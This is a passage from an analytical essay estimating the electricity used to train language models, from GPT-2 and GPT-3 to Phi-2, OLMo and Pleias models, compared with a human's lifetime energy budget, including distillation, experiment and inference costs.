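| Llama 3.2 1B, September 2024 | 46.7 | 6.7 × 10²³ | about 370,000 (H100) | 286 | 498 | Derived from reported carbon emissions |
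| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, September 2024 | 59.7 | 1.7 × 10²³ | – | about 230 | about 400 | Scaled from a metered run |

The scores of the last two models come from Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B*, which describes one of its small models. GPT-3's score comes from the paper that introduced MMLU, and the other scores are the developers' own. The A100 is the Nvidia chip released after the V100 and before the H100. Chip-hours for the two OLMo rows assume each chip drew 600 watts, roughly what Ai2 measured during training.

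Meta reported only carbon emissions for Llama 3.2 1B. Its energy figure in the table assumes that it was trained on electricity as clean as that used for Llama 3.1 8B, for which both energy and emissions are known. Alibaba hasn't published the energy for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, so its figure is scaled up from Ai2's metered 1-billion-parameter run in proportion to compute. The Qwen figure is the least certain in the table.

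Open models with about as many parameters as GPT-3 came earlier, in 2022. Published estimates put the training of Meta's OPT-175B at 324 MWh and that of BLOOM, from an international research collaboration, at 433 MWh. Because both were close to GPT-3 in size and were trained on A100s, much of the fall from GPT-3's 1,287 MWh came from newer chips and from keeping them busier. Neither model belongs in the table, because both scored roughly ten points below GPT-3 on MMLU when Stanford researchers tested all three the same way.

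LLaMA-13B was the first clear case of a much smaller training run catching up with GPT-3. Meta reported that the model beat GPT-3 on most of the tests in its paper, with a thirteenth of the parameters. Meta used the compute to train on more text rather than to add parameters. LLaMA-13B was trained on about a trillion tokens, compared with GPT-3's 300 billion.

The 12.5-fold fall in energy from GPT-3 to LLaMA-13B breaks down as follows:

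- LLaMA-13B needed 4.0 times fewer FLOP.
- The A100's peak efficiency is 1.9 times the V100's.
- Meta kept its chips at about 51% of peak speed, compared with 20% for GPT-3, a further 2.6-fold gain.
- The overhead factor for LLaMA-13B is 1.6 times larger, which offsets part of the gain.

Better use of the chips mattered more than better chips, but it has at most a factor of two left to give.

### How fast the energy fell

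Among models that match GPT-3's score, Phi-2 has the lowest whole-facility figure, at 25 MWh. Microsoft said that it trained this 2.7-billion-parameter model for 14 days on 96 A100 chips. GPT-3 took 52 times as much energy 43 months earlier, so the energy needed fell 3.0-fold a year. From GPT-3 to LLaMA-13B, it fell 2.5-fold a year.

The compute alone fell 14-fold from GPT-3 to Phi-2, or about 2.1-fold a year. This is slower than the 3-fold a year from the study of pre-training, and much slower than the 6-fold and 16-fold estimates. Since December 2023, no model with both a published MMLU score and enough detail to calculate its energy has clearly needed less energy than Phi-2. Averaged from 2020 to October 2026, the energy needed fell about 1.9-fold a year.

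The table understates how much energy could have been saved, because no developer was trying to reach 43.9% with as little energy as possible. Phi-2 scored about 12 points more than GPT-3, and a smaller run might have been enough to tie. Companies also train small models on far more text than would be efficient if they cared only about the cost of training, because small models cost less to run. Morrison and colleagues describe this in their 2025 paper, citing the growth in training text from 1 trillion tokens for the first LLaMA to 15 trillion for the third generation.

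Llama 3.2 1B, an extreme example, has about 140 times fewer parameters than GPT-3, but Meta used more than twice as many FLOP to train it. A model small enough for a phone can take more energy to train than one that needs a server, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to whether training a model fits a human energy budget.

Phi-2's position is also doubtful, for the opposite reason. Microsoft used larger models to write some of its training text and select the rest, and the 25 MWh excludes the electricity those models used. LLaMA-13B had no such help, so it is a safer guide to how much electricity a self-contained training run took.

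### What the metered runs achieved

The earlier calculation of how much compute a human energy budget could power assumed that an H100 delivers 2.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule after losses. Ai2's metered runs all used H100s, so they provide a check on that assumption. The table estimates compute as six FLOP per parameter per token, except for OLMo 1B, for which Ai2 reports the compute directly.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Whole facility (MWh) | Achieved FLOP per joule |
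|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 150M | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 4.2 | 1.0 × 10¹¹ |
| OLMo 700M | 7.1 × 10²¹ | 14 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| OLMo 1B | 2.2 × 10²² | 52 | 1.2 × 10¹¹ |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.7 × 10²³ | 273 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ |
| OLMo 2 13B | 4.4 × 10²³ | 501 | 2.4 × 10¹¹ |

Every run fell short of 2.8 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, and the smaller models generally fell further short. Low utilisation explains most of the gap. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Ai2's report on its second generation of OLMo models, gives the electricity used by the chips alone for the 7-billion-parameter model as 131 MWh. At 600 watts per chip, that is about 218,000 chip-hours, so the chips ran at about 22% of peak rather than the assumed 40%. Meta got more computation per joule from older A100s than Ai2 did from H100s in this run.

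Ai2 wasn't trying to save electricity on its smallest models, and several of them were internal experiments. A careful developer could use less, and a contest described below suggests how much less. But at the efficiency of the 700-million-parameter run, the whole-body budget of 17.5 MWh is enough for about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, half of what the earlier assumption gives.

The metered figures also contain small inconsistencies. The first OLMo paper, *OLMo* (2024), gives a total of 239 MWh, including cooling, for its two 7-billion-parameter models. The 2025 paper gives 149 and 114 MWh for the same pair, or 1.1 times as much in total, probably because cooling was counted twice in the second total or left out of the first. For OLMo 2 13B, the 2025 paper gives 230 MWh, but the carbon emissions it reports imply 288. Adding cooling to the 257 MWh that Ai2's report gives for the chips also yields 288, so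 the table starts from that figure. Errors of 10% to 25% are tolerable in a comparison where the totals differ by factors of ten.

Metering shows that the figures Meta derived from rated power are somewhat high. Morrison and colleagues found in 2025 that an H100 rated at 700 watts drew just over 600 on average during training, and about 100 whenever the system paused to save a copy of the model. Applying the same correction to an A100 would lower the estimate for Phi-2 from 25 MWh to about 21 MWh, which is still above the whole-body budget.

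### Has any run at GPT-3's level fitted a human budget?

Phi-2's 14 MWh, which covers only the chips and their cooling, is under the whole-body budget, but including the rest of the server puts it over. No run in the table comes near the brain-only budget of 3.5 MWh.

Ai2's OLMo 2 1B, released in 2025, was trained with 3.5 × 10²² FLOP, a ninth of GPT-3's compute. It probably used about 80 MWh, judging by the metered electricity use of OLMo 1B. After instruction tuning, it scored 40.0 on MMLU, just below GPT-3. OLMo 1B, which used 52 MWh, scored 36.6.

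Among the small models in Ai2's comparison, compute predicts MMLU scores poorly. SmolLM2 1.7B took 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP and scored 34.3, while Qwen 2.5 1.5B took 1.7 × 10²³ and scored 59.7. OLMo 2 1B beat SmolLM2 with a third of its compute. On the average of all ten tests, OLMo 2 1B beat Qwen, 42.7 to 41.7, with a fifth of the compute. Which model looks most efficient therefore depends on whether the target is MMLU or the average.

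The French AI company Pleias announced two much smaller runs in November 2025, both using text that other models had written to teach reasoning. *SYNTH*, its announcement, puts the final runs at less than 1,000 H100-hours. At the 1.28 kilowatt-hours per chip-hour that Ai2's Olmo 3 7B used, everything included, they would have taken under 1.3 MWh, well below the brain-only budget.

The smaller of the two, *Monad*, has 56 million parameters and trained in a little under six hours on 16 chips, using about 120 kilowatt-hours. It scored close to 30% on MMLU, better than guessing but far below GPT-3's 43.9%. The larger, *Baguettotron*, has 321 million parameters. Pleias calls it the best in its class on MMLU and other tests, but that doesn't establish that it matches GPT-3's score.

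If Baguettotron did reach GPT-3's score, the energy needed to train a model to that level would have fallen about 1,000-fold in five and a half years, or 3.5-fold a year. That figure would apply only to the final training run and this one test, and would leave out the electricity the teacher models used. Baguettotron would still not be a substitute for GPT-3, because a model of its size can store far fewer facts than one with 175 billion parameters, and its training text concentrates on the kind of reasoning that such tests reward.

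### GPT-2's level and the speed contests

OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, is a much easier target, and its original training run may already have fitted within the whole-body budget. Andrej Karpathy puts the cost of that run at $43,000, which corresponds to about 5,400 hours on a Google board with four TPU v3 chips at the 2019 rental price of $8 an hour. Patterson and colleagues measured an average of 283 watts per chip, including its share of the server. With a PUE of 1.1, the total comes to 6.7 MWh.

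A second estimate is lower. Epoch AI estimates GPT-2's training compute at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would take 4.2 MWh at the speed and power that Patterson and colleagues report for T5 on the same kind of chip. By both estimates, training GPT-2 when it came out took less energy than the whole-body budget and slightly more than the brain-only one.

Karpathy's nanochat, which matched GPT-2 for $73, trained for about three hours on a server with eight H100s, or 24 chip-hours, and used 31 kilowatt-hours. A human brain uses that much energy in about nine weeks, and a whole body in 13 days. The energy needed to train a model to GPT-2's level has fallen 135-fold to 215-fold in seven years, or 2.0-fold to 2.2-fold a year, a good deal less than the 600-fold fall in cost.

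The modded-nanoGPT speed contest measures improvements in training methods more cleanly, because its rules fix both the hardware and the target. Contestants train a model on eight H100s until its loss on held-out web text falls to 3.28, the level Karpathy reached when he reproduced the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

| Run | Chip-hours | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters, 2019 | about 21,500 (TPU v3) | 4 to 7 MWh |
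| nanochat, matching it on tests, early 2026 | 24 (H100) | 31 kWh |
| Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, May 2024 | 6 (H100) | 7.7 kWh |
| modded-nanoGPT record, January 2025 | 0.4 (H100) | 0.5 kWh |

Training time fell from 45 minutes to 3 in under eight months. The text needed fell about 14-fold, from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion, so nearly all of the 15-fold saving in time came from needing less text to learn as much. The main contributors were Muon, a new method for updating the parameters, and many changes to the network. A human body uses half a kilowatt-hour in five hours.

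This is by far the fastest fall at a fixed level for which the hardware is known, and it happened in a very small run, where scale-dependent methods should help least. But it is a poor basis for estimating a long-term rate. Karpathy's reproduction used a deliberately simple recipe, so the early records used improvements that other developers already knew about. The record then stayed near three minutes until mid-2025, although contestants have lowered it since.

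The contest also tests only one ability, predicting web text as well as the smallest GPT-2, and contestants can tune every setting to that one score. Nobody has run an equivalent contest at GPT-3's level, where each attempt would use tens of thousands of times as much electricity.

### The best score at each amount of compute

A large study of open models may help explain why the energy needed to train a model to GPT-3's level has fallen more slowly than the estimated yearly rates suggest. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for about 5,000 existing models and tested some 2,000 more, from 2022 to 2026. Most were made by different developers tuning a smaller number of base models. For each model, they recorded the compute used to pre-train its base model and the model's own scores on six tests.

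The team then estimated a ceiling, the score that 98% of models with a given amount of compute don't exceed. The formula is an S-shaped curve:

ceiling = y₀ + L × σ(a + b × log₁₀ C)

C is the pre-training compute, y₀ is the lowest level of the ceiling, L is how far it can rise, and a and b set where and how steeply it does. Using 98% instead of the single best model makes the estimate less sensitive to a few odd results. At 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times GPT-3's compute, the ceilings are:

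| Test | What it covers | Ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% |
| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning, a harder MMLU | 56% |
| MATH, level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% |

To see whether the ceiling moves, the team fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, using four periods that end in March 2025. If methods were improving quickly, many more than 2% of the newer models should have beaten the older ceiling. The share of newer models under the older ceiling stayed within two percentage points of 98% on BBH, MMLU-Pro, MuSR and GPQA. The ceiling rose clearly on MATH and slightly on IFEval.

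Taken at face value, a stable ceiling means that the compute needed for a given score hardly fell on four of the six tests. That conflicts with a decline of 6-fold or 16-fold a year, but partly because a check on the top 2% of models might miss small gains. The last three periods are three months each, and with the slope Mertens and colleagues found for MMLU-Pro, a 6-fold yearly saving would raise a score of 50% to only about 54% in that time.

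Over a full year the same saving would raise the score to about 65%, a gain that would be easy to see. Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison over a longer period. The models they tested themselves were released between April 2024 and March 2026 and include new families such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3. On most tests, the best of these stayed within the ceiling from the older models, with MATH as the main exception. This is good evidence that the compute open models need for knowledge-heavy tests hasn't fallen rapidly. It also fits the finding by Mertens and colleagues that their measure of shared progress on MMLU-Pro didn't improve after the middle period of their data.

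The study doesn't rule out fast catch-up progress. Catch-up estimates follow the most efficient model at each date, while the ceiling excludes the top 2% by design, so a few very efficient models, perhaps including Phi-2's successors, can set records without raising the ceiling. The compute figures cover only pre-training, and the sample contains only open models, many of which are later versions of old base models.

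Zhang and colleagues compared base models with their tuned versions and found that the base models were already close to the ceiling on MMLU-Pro but well below it on MATH and IFEval. So further training on problems with checkable answers can improve a model's mathematics a great deal, but its general knowledge much less. GPT-3's MMLU score mostly reflects knowledge, whereas a person's education includes both knowledge and mathematics.

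Even in mathematics, the best scores on the MATH benchmark rose among models trained with large amounts of compute, with little sign of a general rise among those trained with less. This makes it seem less likely that a capable model could be trained on 17.5 MWh, though the sample contains few recent models that small.

Comparing models by parameters instead of compute can make progress look faster. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best 13-billion-parameter models improved from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, and from 3% to 94% on MATH, between the earliest and latest dates in their data. Developers now train models of that size on much more text, so at least part of the improvement comes from using more compute. People who claim that a small model now matches a much larger old one often leave this out.

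### Different protocols and contaminated tests

MMLU scores also depend on how the test is run. In 2023, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, found that LLaMA-65B scored 63.7% under one widely used implementation and 48.8% under another. Both used the same questions, but one compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D, while the other compared the full text of the answers. Of the models in the table above, only Qwen 2.5 1.5B beats GPT-3 by more than this 15-point gap.

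Tuning has a similar effect. Meta reports that Llama 3.2 1B scored 32.2 before instruction tuning and 49.3 after it, while Ai2 found 46.7 for the tuned version. GPT-3, which had no such tuning, scored 43.9%, so Llama 3.2 1B is below it before tuning and above it after. The tuned version is a reasonable choice for comparing energy, since tuning adds little to the electricity used in training. Turning the base Olmo 3 7B into its instruction-following version took about 4.6 MWh, compared with 315 MWh to train the base. But some of the measured saving then comes from GPT-3 not having been tuned.

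Test questions can also leak into training text (contamination). MMLU appeared in September 2020, after GPT-3, so OpenAI couldn't have trained GPT-3 on the benchmark itself, although some of the questions came from practice exams already online. The training text of every later model in the table could have included it. The comparison therefore tends to favour the newer models, by an amount nobody can measure from the scores alone.

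For recent tests, a check is possible. Zhang and colleagues looked at AIME 2025, a competition for high-school students held in February 2025. Models released before that date can't have seen the questions. The team predicted each model's AIME score from its score on an older mathematics test, MATH-500, and asked whether models released later did better than predicted:

log-odds(AIME) = α + β × log-odds(MATH-500) + γ × (released after AIME)

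A positive γ would suggest contamination. Across 90 models, γ was positive, but its p-value was 0.15, so a difference that large could easily arise by chance. The team found no clear sign of contamination but couldn't rule out a modest amount. The method also can't detect contamination of MATH-500 itself, because all the models came out after it.

Deliberately preparing a model for a kind of test is harder to detect, since it involves no leaked questions. Kaliaperumal describes a case from July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, nearly four times the previous record. On a separate set of puzzles that Anthropic hadn't seen, Opus 5 only tied with Kimi K3 and Anthropic's own Claude Fable 5. Kaliaperumal considers this consistent with training on similar puzzles. Baguettotron raises the same concern about MMLU. Pleias could track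 its models' MMLU scores from very early in training, which makes it easy to choose a design that does well on that test in particular.

These problems mostly make newer models look better compared with GPT-3 than their general abilities justify. They matter least for LLaMA-13B, which beat GPT-3 on many different tests, and most for the smallest and most recent candidates, for which the energy savings would be largest.

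## What does the electricity of the final training run leave out?

The energy totals for Phi-2 and Baguettotron, two of the lowest-energy candidates for matching GPT-3, leave out the electricity that larger models consumed in writing training text for them. Like other totals for a final training run, they also omit the experiments that came before the run and the extra computation some models do each time they answer. Each of these can take more energy than the final run.

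### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). One version trains the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, whereas ordinary text shows only which token came next. The student therefore learns more from each position and needs fewer examples.

A looser version needs only the teacher's writing. The teacher produces answers, explanations or whole documents, known as synthetic data, and the student trains on them as it would on any other text. This saves compute because developers can generate exactly what the student lacks, such as worked solutions to a kind of problem that the web covers badly. Developers train large models on synthetic data too. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), Meta made substantial use of it at several stages of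 training Llama 3. Most of the successes so far are in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the output.

The teacher model can belong to a competitor. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models. At 0.6 watt-hours each, Ostrovsky's figure for a short chatbot message, those exchanges would have used about 8 MWh. Long answers would have used far more.

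Ai2 has estimated the electricity used to generate synthetic data for its Olmo 3 family, which has models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Morrison and colleagues reported in 2026 that this took 4.9 million processor-hours on the Frontier supercomputer and emitted an estimated 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At their rate of 0.332 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, that is about 2,030 MWh, slightly more than the 1,947 MWh used by all the family's final training runs. The estimate is rough, because it assumes 200 watts per processor and seems to apply the overhead of Ai2's Texas data centre to a different machine. Some of the processor-hours also went to discarding problems that were too easy for the model.

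### Charging the student for its teacher

Suppose a developer trains a student model with a billion parameters on a trillion tokens, and a teacher model generated a tenth of those tokens. By the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, the student's training run takes 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. At the efficiency of Ai2's 700-million-parameter run, 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, the run would use 12 MWh, which is within the whole-body budget of 17.5 MWh.

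OLMo 2 13B is a convenient teacher because Ai2 measured the energy it used in both training and answering prompts. In 2025 tests, Morrison and colleagues sent it 2,400 prompts at once. It generated about 210 tokens per prompt, and the one H100 running it used 0.033 kWh in total. That is 0.065 kWh per million tokens, or 0.14 with Ai2's later factors for the rest of the server and the cooling. At the higher rate, generating 100 billion tokens takes about 14 MWh. Training the student and generating its text together take 26 MWh, which is over the budget.

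Training the teacher model took about 501 MWh. The student's share of that depends on what else the teacher is used for. One reasonable rule is to divide the energy in proportion to the tokens the teacher generates over its lifetime.

| What the total includes | Energy (MWh) |
|---|---|
| Student's final run | 12 |
| Also generating the teacher's text | 26 |
| Also 1% of the teacher's training | 31 |
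| Also 10% of the teacher's training | 76 |
| Also all of the teacher's training | 527 |

For a popular commercial model, the share would be very small. Morrison and colleagues noted in 2025 that the largest providers were producing up to hundreds of billions of tokens a day, so the student's training text might be a day's output or less. But if a company builds a teacher mainly to train one student, the teacher's training makes up nearly all of the total.

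The energy needed to generate text also varies. When Ai2 trained the reasoning version of its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, generating the practice answers took 86 MWh for about 19 billion tokens, or 4.6 kilowatt-hours per million tokens. That is 34 times the figure for OLMo 2 13B. The Olmo 3 model is 2.5 times larger, and its answers averaged over 10,000 tokens, a length that is probably harder to generate efficiently in bulk. At that rate, generating the student's 100 billion tokens would take 460 MWh, nearly as much as training OLMo 2 13B. A student that learns from long written reasoning could therefore use little energy in its final training run but a very large amount in total.

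### Experiments and failed runs

Before a final run, developers search for good settings, compare mixtures of data, test changes on small models and abandon runs that go wrong. Denain and Wu estimated the share of companies' research spending on compute that goes to the final runs of released models. For OpenAI, they used Epoch AI's earlier estimate for 2024. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, they took total research spending on compute from stock-market filings and calculated the cost of the final runs from training compute, assumed utilisation and rental prices.

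Ai2's figures in the table are for electricity, not money. The two rows cover its earlier models of up to 13 billion parameters and Olmo 3, without the synthetic data.

| Developer | Measure | Share for final runs | Total as a multiple of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Spending | 9.6% | 10 |
| Z.ai, 2024–25 | Spending | 12.3% | 8 |
| MiniMax, 2024–25 | Spending | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Ai2, earlier models | Electricity | 67% | 1.5 |
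| Ai2, Olmo 3 | Electricity | 19% | 5.3 |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo, its video model, whose training cost outsiders can only guess. Without Hailuo in the final runs, the share falls to about 12%. Spending also doesn't track electricity exactly, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do. The difference was small in Ai2's records for Olmo 3, though, where development took 82.2% of the chip-hours and 80.9% of the chips' energy.

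Ai2's own multiple rose from 1.5 to 5.3 between the two papers. For the earlier models, 813 development runs used 459 MWh and the final runs used 913 MWh, counting only chips and cooling. The 2026 paper says development accounted for about 50% of total compute for the earlier models, but in the 2025 figures, it accounted for 41% of the chip-hours and a third of the energy. The increase is large by any of these measures.

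Morrison and colleagues attribute it to the number of stages in training. The earlier models needed one main round of experiments, while Olmo 3 needed at least six, because each added stage has its own settings and data to choose. Experiments exceeded final runs by the widest margin in the stage after pre-training, when Ai2 trains on carefully selected text. The final runs for that stage took 62,000 chip-hours, and the experiments took 2.4 million, almost twice as many as all the final pre-training runs combined. If better data is the main reason training compute is falling, part of the saving in the final run comes from using more electricity beforehand to choose the data.

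Development can also account for a large share of the energy used to build small models. Ai2's 2025 figures imply that it used about 109 MWh on experiments with 1-billion-parameter models, compared with 30 MWh for the final run of OLMo 1B. A model whose final run uses no more energy than a human lifetime of learning could easily use several times that amount once experiments are included.

A developer who follows others should need fewer experiments. Denain and Wu point out that if most spending goes on exploration, a competitor who learns what works could repeat the result for a fraction of the cost. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits this, but Z.ai's share doesn't clearly fit, and three companies are too few to settle the question. In another essay, Epoch AI notes that both Chinese companies still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so copying hasn't removed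 the cost of experiments. Someone who reruns a published recipe, such as one of Ai2's, can skip nearly all of them. Development energy is therefore part of the energy needed to find an efficient method, but adds little to the energy needed to use that method again.

Making the chips takes energy too. Morrison and colleagues estimate that manufacturing accounts for about 4% of Olmo 3's total carbon emissions, but chip makers don't publish the data needed to check this.

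### Reasoning before answering

Published energy figures often cover only pre-training, but the final run of a reasoning model also includes reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model attempts many problems, writing out long chains of working before each answer, and a program rewards the correct answers.

For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the stages specific to the reasoning version took 98 MWh, compared with 5.7 MWh for the instruction-following version. Generating the practice answers accounted for 87% of the 98 MWh. The chips that updated the model sat idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for those answers. Across both model sizes, reinforcement learning added 5 to 6 points over the previous stage on tests of complex reasoning and 8 to 13 points on tests of following instructions.

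The 98 MWh is small next to the 1,515 MWh that went into the shared base model, but it is more than five times the whole-body budget. Even for the 7-billion-parameter model, the reasoning stages took 8.5 MWh, about half of that budget, not counting pre-training.

The electricity that reasoning models use when they answer doesn't appear in any training figure. In tests by the AI Energy Score project, reasoning models used on average 100 times as much power to answer 1,000 prompts as models without reasoning, according to Bloomberg's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025). A day later, Fortune (2025) gave the multiple as 30, so the average isn't settled. The increase also differs a great deal between models. The largest of OpenAI's gpt-oss models used only 60% more at its highest reasoning setting (8,504 watt-hours) than at its lowest (5,313 watt-hours).

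Testing a model uses little electricity compared with training it. Qwen3-30B-A3B used 60 million tokens on the Artificial Analysis index, which would take under 0.3 MWh even at the high rate of 4.6 kilowatt-hours per million tokens. The electricity for running a model becomes important when people use it heavily.

Suppose two models reach the same score. One took 100 MWh to train and uses 200 tokens per answer, while the other took 10 MWh and uses 10,000. At 0.14 kilowatt-hours per million tokens, an answer takes 0.03 watt-hours with the first model and 1.4 with the second. The second model's extra energy use per answer would cancel the 90 MWh saved in training after about 66 million answers, or about 2 million at the higher rate. The largest providers could produce the 660 billion tokens for 66 million answers within days. Comparing the two models by training energy alone would make the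 second look ten times as efficient.

Extra reasoning can replace only so much training. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that more compute at answering time could make a model as capable as one with a much larger training run, but that many current techniques reach a plateau. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times as much compute for each answer might be unable to use most of it well.

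### How long does the answering cost last?

Ord argued in a later post that the cost of generating answers will be a lasting burden. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) sets out his argument and replies to it. Ord starts from the claim that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make productive use of longer outputs, so developers have to pay for those longer outputs to get the benefit. That cost recurs with every use, whereas the cost of training can be spread over more users.

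Ord also thinks that reinforcement learning gives poor returns. OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model, charted scores on a mathematics competition. Using about 100 times as much compute for answering raised the score from around 20% to around 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from around 33% to around 66%. If each 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning gives half the gain, matching the larger gain takes two such increases, or 10,000 times as much training. Ord found that later OpenAI models were broadly consistent with this.

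Epoch AI agrees that, for tasks a model can already solve by thinking longer, using more compute to answer often works better than more reinforcement learning. But it doubts the figure of 10,000. OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' compute axes, and the slopes rest on a few data points. The result is also sensitive to rounding, as the quoted scores of 60 points against 33 give about 4,300-fold instead of 10,000-fold. Epoch AI also cites a study in which one reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of another, though at much smaller scales than o1.

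Its main objection is that the cost of answering at a fixed level of ability falls very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about 3-fold in eight months, or about 5-fold a year. Prices include profit margins, so electricity use could be falling faster or slower.

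Epoch AI also cautions that models below some size may never have strong general abilities, however they learn, and that heavily distilled models seem more brittle than their test scores suggest. Distillation, in which a small model learns from reasoning written out by a large one, is one of the main ways to reduce the electricity used in answering. Generating that reasoning also takes electricity, which offsets some of the saving.

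The two sides are partly answering different questions. Ord is concerned with new capabilities, for which companies pay the full cost of long reasoning when they first appear, while Epoch AI's evidence is about existing ones. The cost of answering is a weaker objection for an old capability such as GPT-3's than for a model that has just reached a new level, because that cost is likely to shrink along with the cost of training.

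### Should a distilled model count?

Scher includes distilled models in his estimates of catch-up progress. He sees no principled reason to leave them out, because developers will by default use existing models to write training text or do research for new ones. He allows exceptions when a company restricts access to its models, and cites a report that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude.

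*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves distilled models out of its main estimate because their own training runs don't include the teacher's compute. Rohin Shah, the Google DeepMind researcher who debated Scher, co-wrote the paper. In the debate, he said that estimates based only on pre-training understate catch-up progress because they ignore distillation and post-training. Shah and Scher therefore disagree less than the paper's choice of data suggests.

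The choice hardly changes the paper's rate, which is 6-fold a year one way and 5-fold the other. It is also hard to apply consistently, since developers often don't say whether they trained a model on another model's outputs. Denain and Wu mention tests in which Z.ai's GLM-5 often identified itself as Claude. That could mean Z.ai trained it on Claude's outputs, or only that the web text in its training data contained some.

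When a single run uses about as much energy as the human budget, the choice of what to count can determine whether it falls above or below that budget. The student model, for example, needs 12 MWh alone and 26 MWh with the electricity used to generate its training text. The case for counting the text is stronger than the case for counting the teacher's own training, because a developer who starts without the text has to generate it. But once someone publishes the text, later developers can reuse it with almost no additional electricity. The teacher's training is harder to assign to the student, because the teacher usually exists for other reasons.

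The human budgets also leave out the energy teachers used, so the electricity of the student model's final run alone is the closer match to a person's food. A distilled model could therefore meet a human budget for learning with a teacher's help, but that wouldn't show that a model could learn the same things from human writing alone with the same amount of electricity.

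## When would each level of capability reach a human lifetime's energy?

A crossing date depends on four numbers: the energy of the original training run (E₀), the human budget (Eₕ), the yearly fall in compute from better methods (a) and the yearly gain in energy efficiency from better chips (h). The two gains multiply, so a run that reaches the same level t years later needs:

E₀ ÷ (a × h)^t

The crossing comes when this equals Eₕ, so (a × h)^t = E₀ ÷ Eₕ. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

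t = ln(E₀ ÷ Eₕ) ÷ ln(a × h)

Here t is the number of years since the original model's release. The formula assumes that both rates hold steady, that small runs save as large a share as big ones, and that utilisation and overhead don't change. It also assumes that someone tries to reach the old level with as little energy as possible.

The date depends on the logarithms of the two energies, so if E₀ or Eₕ is wrong by a factor of k, the date moves by only ln k ÷ ln(a × h) years. The table combines the slow, middle and fast rates for methods with a gain of 40% a year for chips.

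| Yearly fall in compute | Yearly fall in energy | Time for energy to halve | Effect of a tenfold error in energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2-fold | 5.8 months | 19 months |
| 6-fold | 8.4-fold | 3.9 months | 13 months |
| 16-fold | 22.4-fold | 2.7 months | 9 months |

### GPT-3's level

GPT-3's run took 1,287 MWh, about 370 times the brain-only budget of 3.5 MWh. At the slow rate, the calculation is:

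t = ln(368) ÷ ln(4.2) = 5.91 ÷ 1.44 = 4.1 years

OpenAI published GPT-3 in late May 2020, so the crossing falls in mid-2024. The whole-body budget is five times larger, so the same formula gives a crossing in May 2023.

No published run met either date. The next table compares the formula's energy with the lowest documented figure for any model that had matched GPT-3's MMLU score by then.

| Date | Formula at the slow rate | Lowest documented run |
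|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 1,287 MWh | 1,287 MWh (GPT-3) |
| May 2021 | 306 MWh | 1,287 MWh (GPT-3) |
| May 2022 | 73 MWh | 1,287 MWh (GPT-3) |
| May 2023 | 17 MWh | 103 MWh (LLaMA-13B) |
| May 2024 | 4.1 MWh | 25 MWh (Phi-2) |
| October 2026 | 0.14 MWh | 25 MWh (Phi-2) |

In both 2023 and 2024, the best documented run used about six times as much energy as the formula gives. The gap is now about 180-fold, much of it because nobody has tried to set a record at such a low score. But Monad, the smaller of the two Pleias models, used about 0.12 MWh, close to the formula's figure for today, and scored far below GPT-3. So even the slow rate of decline is probably too fast for runs this small.

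GPT-3's score is nevertheless within reach of the whole-body budget of 17.5 MWh. Phi-2 took 2.3 × 10²² FLOP to train, which would use about 15 MWh on a B200 chip at 4.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. Repeating that run on current chips would therefore fit the budget without any improvement in methods, provided we don't count the larger models that helped write its training text. LLaMA-13B had no such help, and its run would use about 49 MWh on the same chips, nearly three times the budget. To fit the brain-only budget, Phi-2's compute would have to fall 4-fold, or LLaMA-13B's 14-fold.

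### How much energy GPT-4 and Grok 4 took

OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4's cluster or the length of its training run. Most estimates start from 25,000 A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. Farrow (2025), in *Musings on LLMs*, attributes those numbers to leaked data and says a server with eight A100s uses 6.5 kilowatts. At that rate, 3,125 servers would draw about 20 megawatts and use 49 GWh over 100 days (a gigawatt-hour is 1,000 MWh). Tor Björn Minde, of the Swedish research institute RISE, rounds this to 50.

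Other estimates bracket this figure:

- EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a report that the American electric power research institute wrote with Epoch AI, puts the cluster's power at 22 megawatts. Over 95 days, that comes to 50 GWh.
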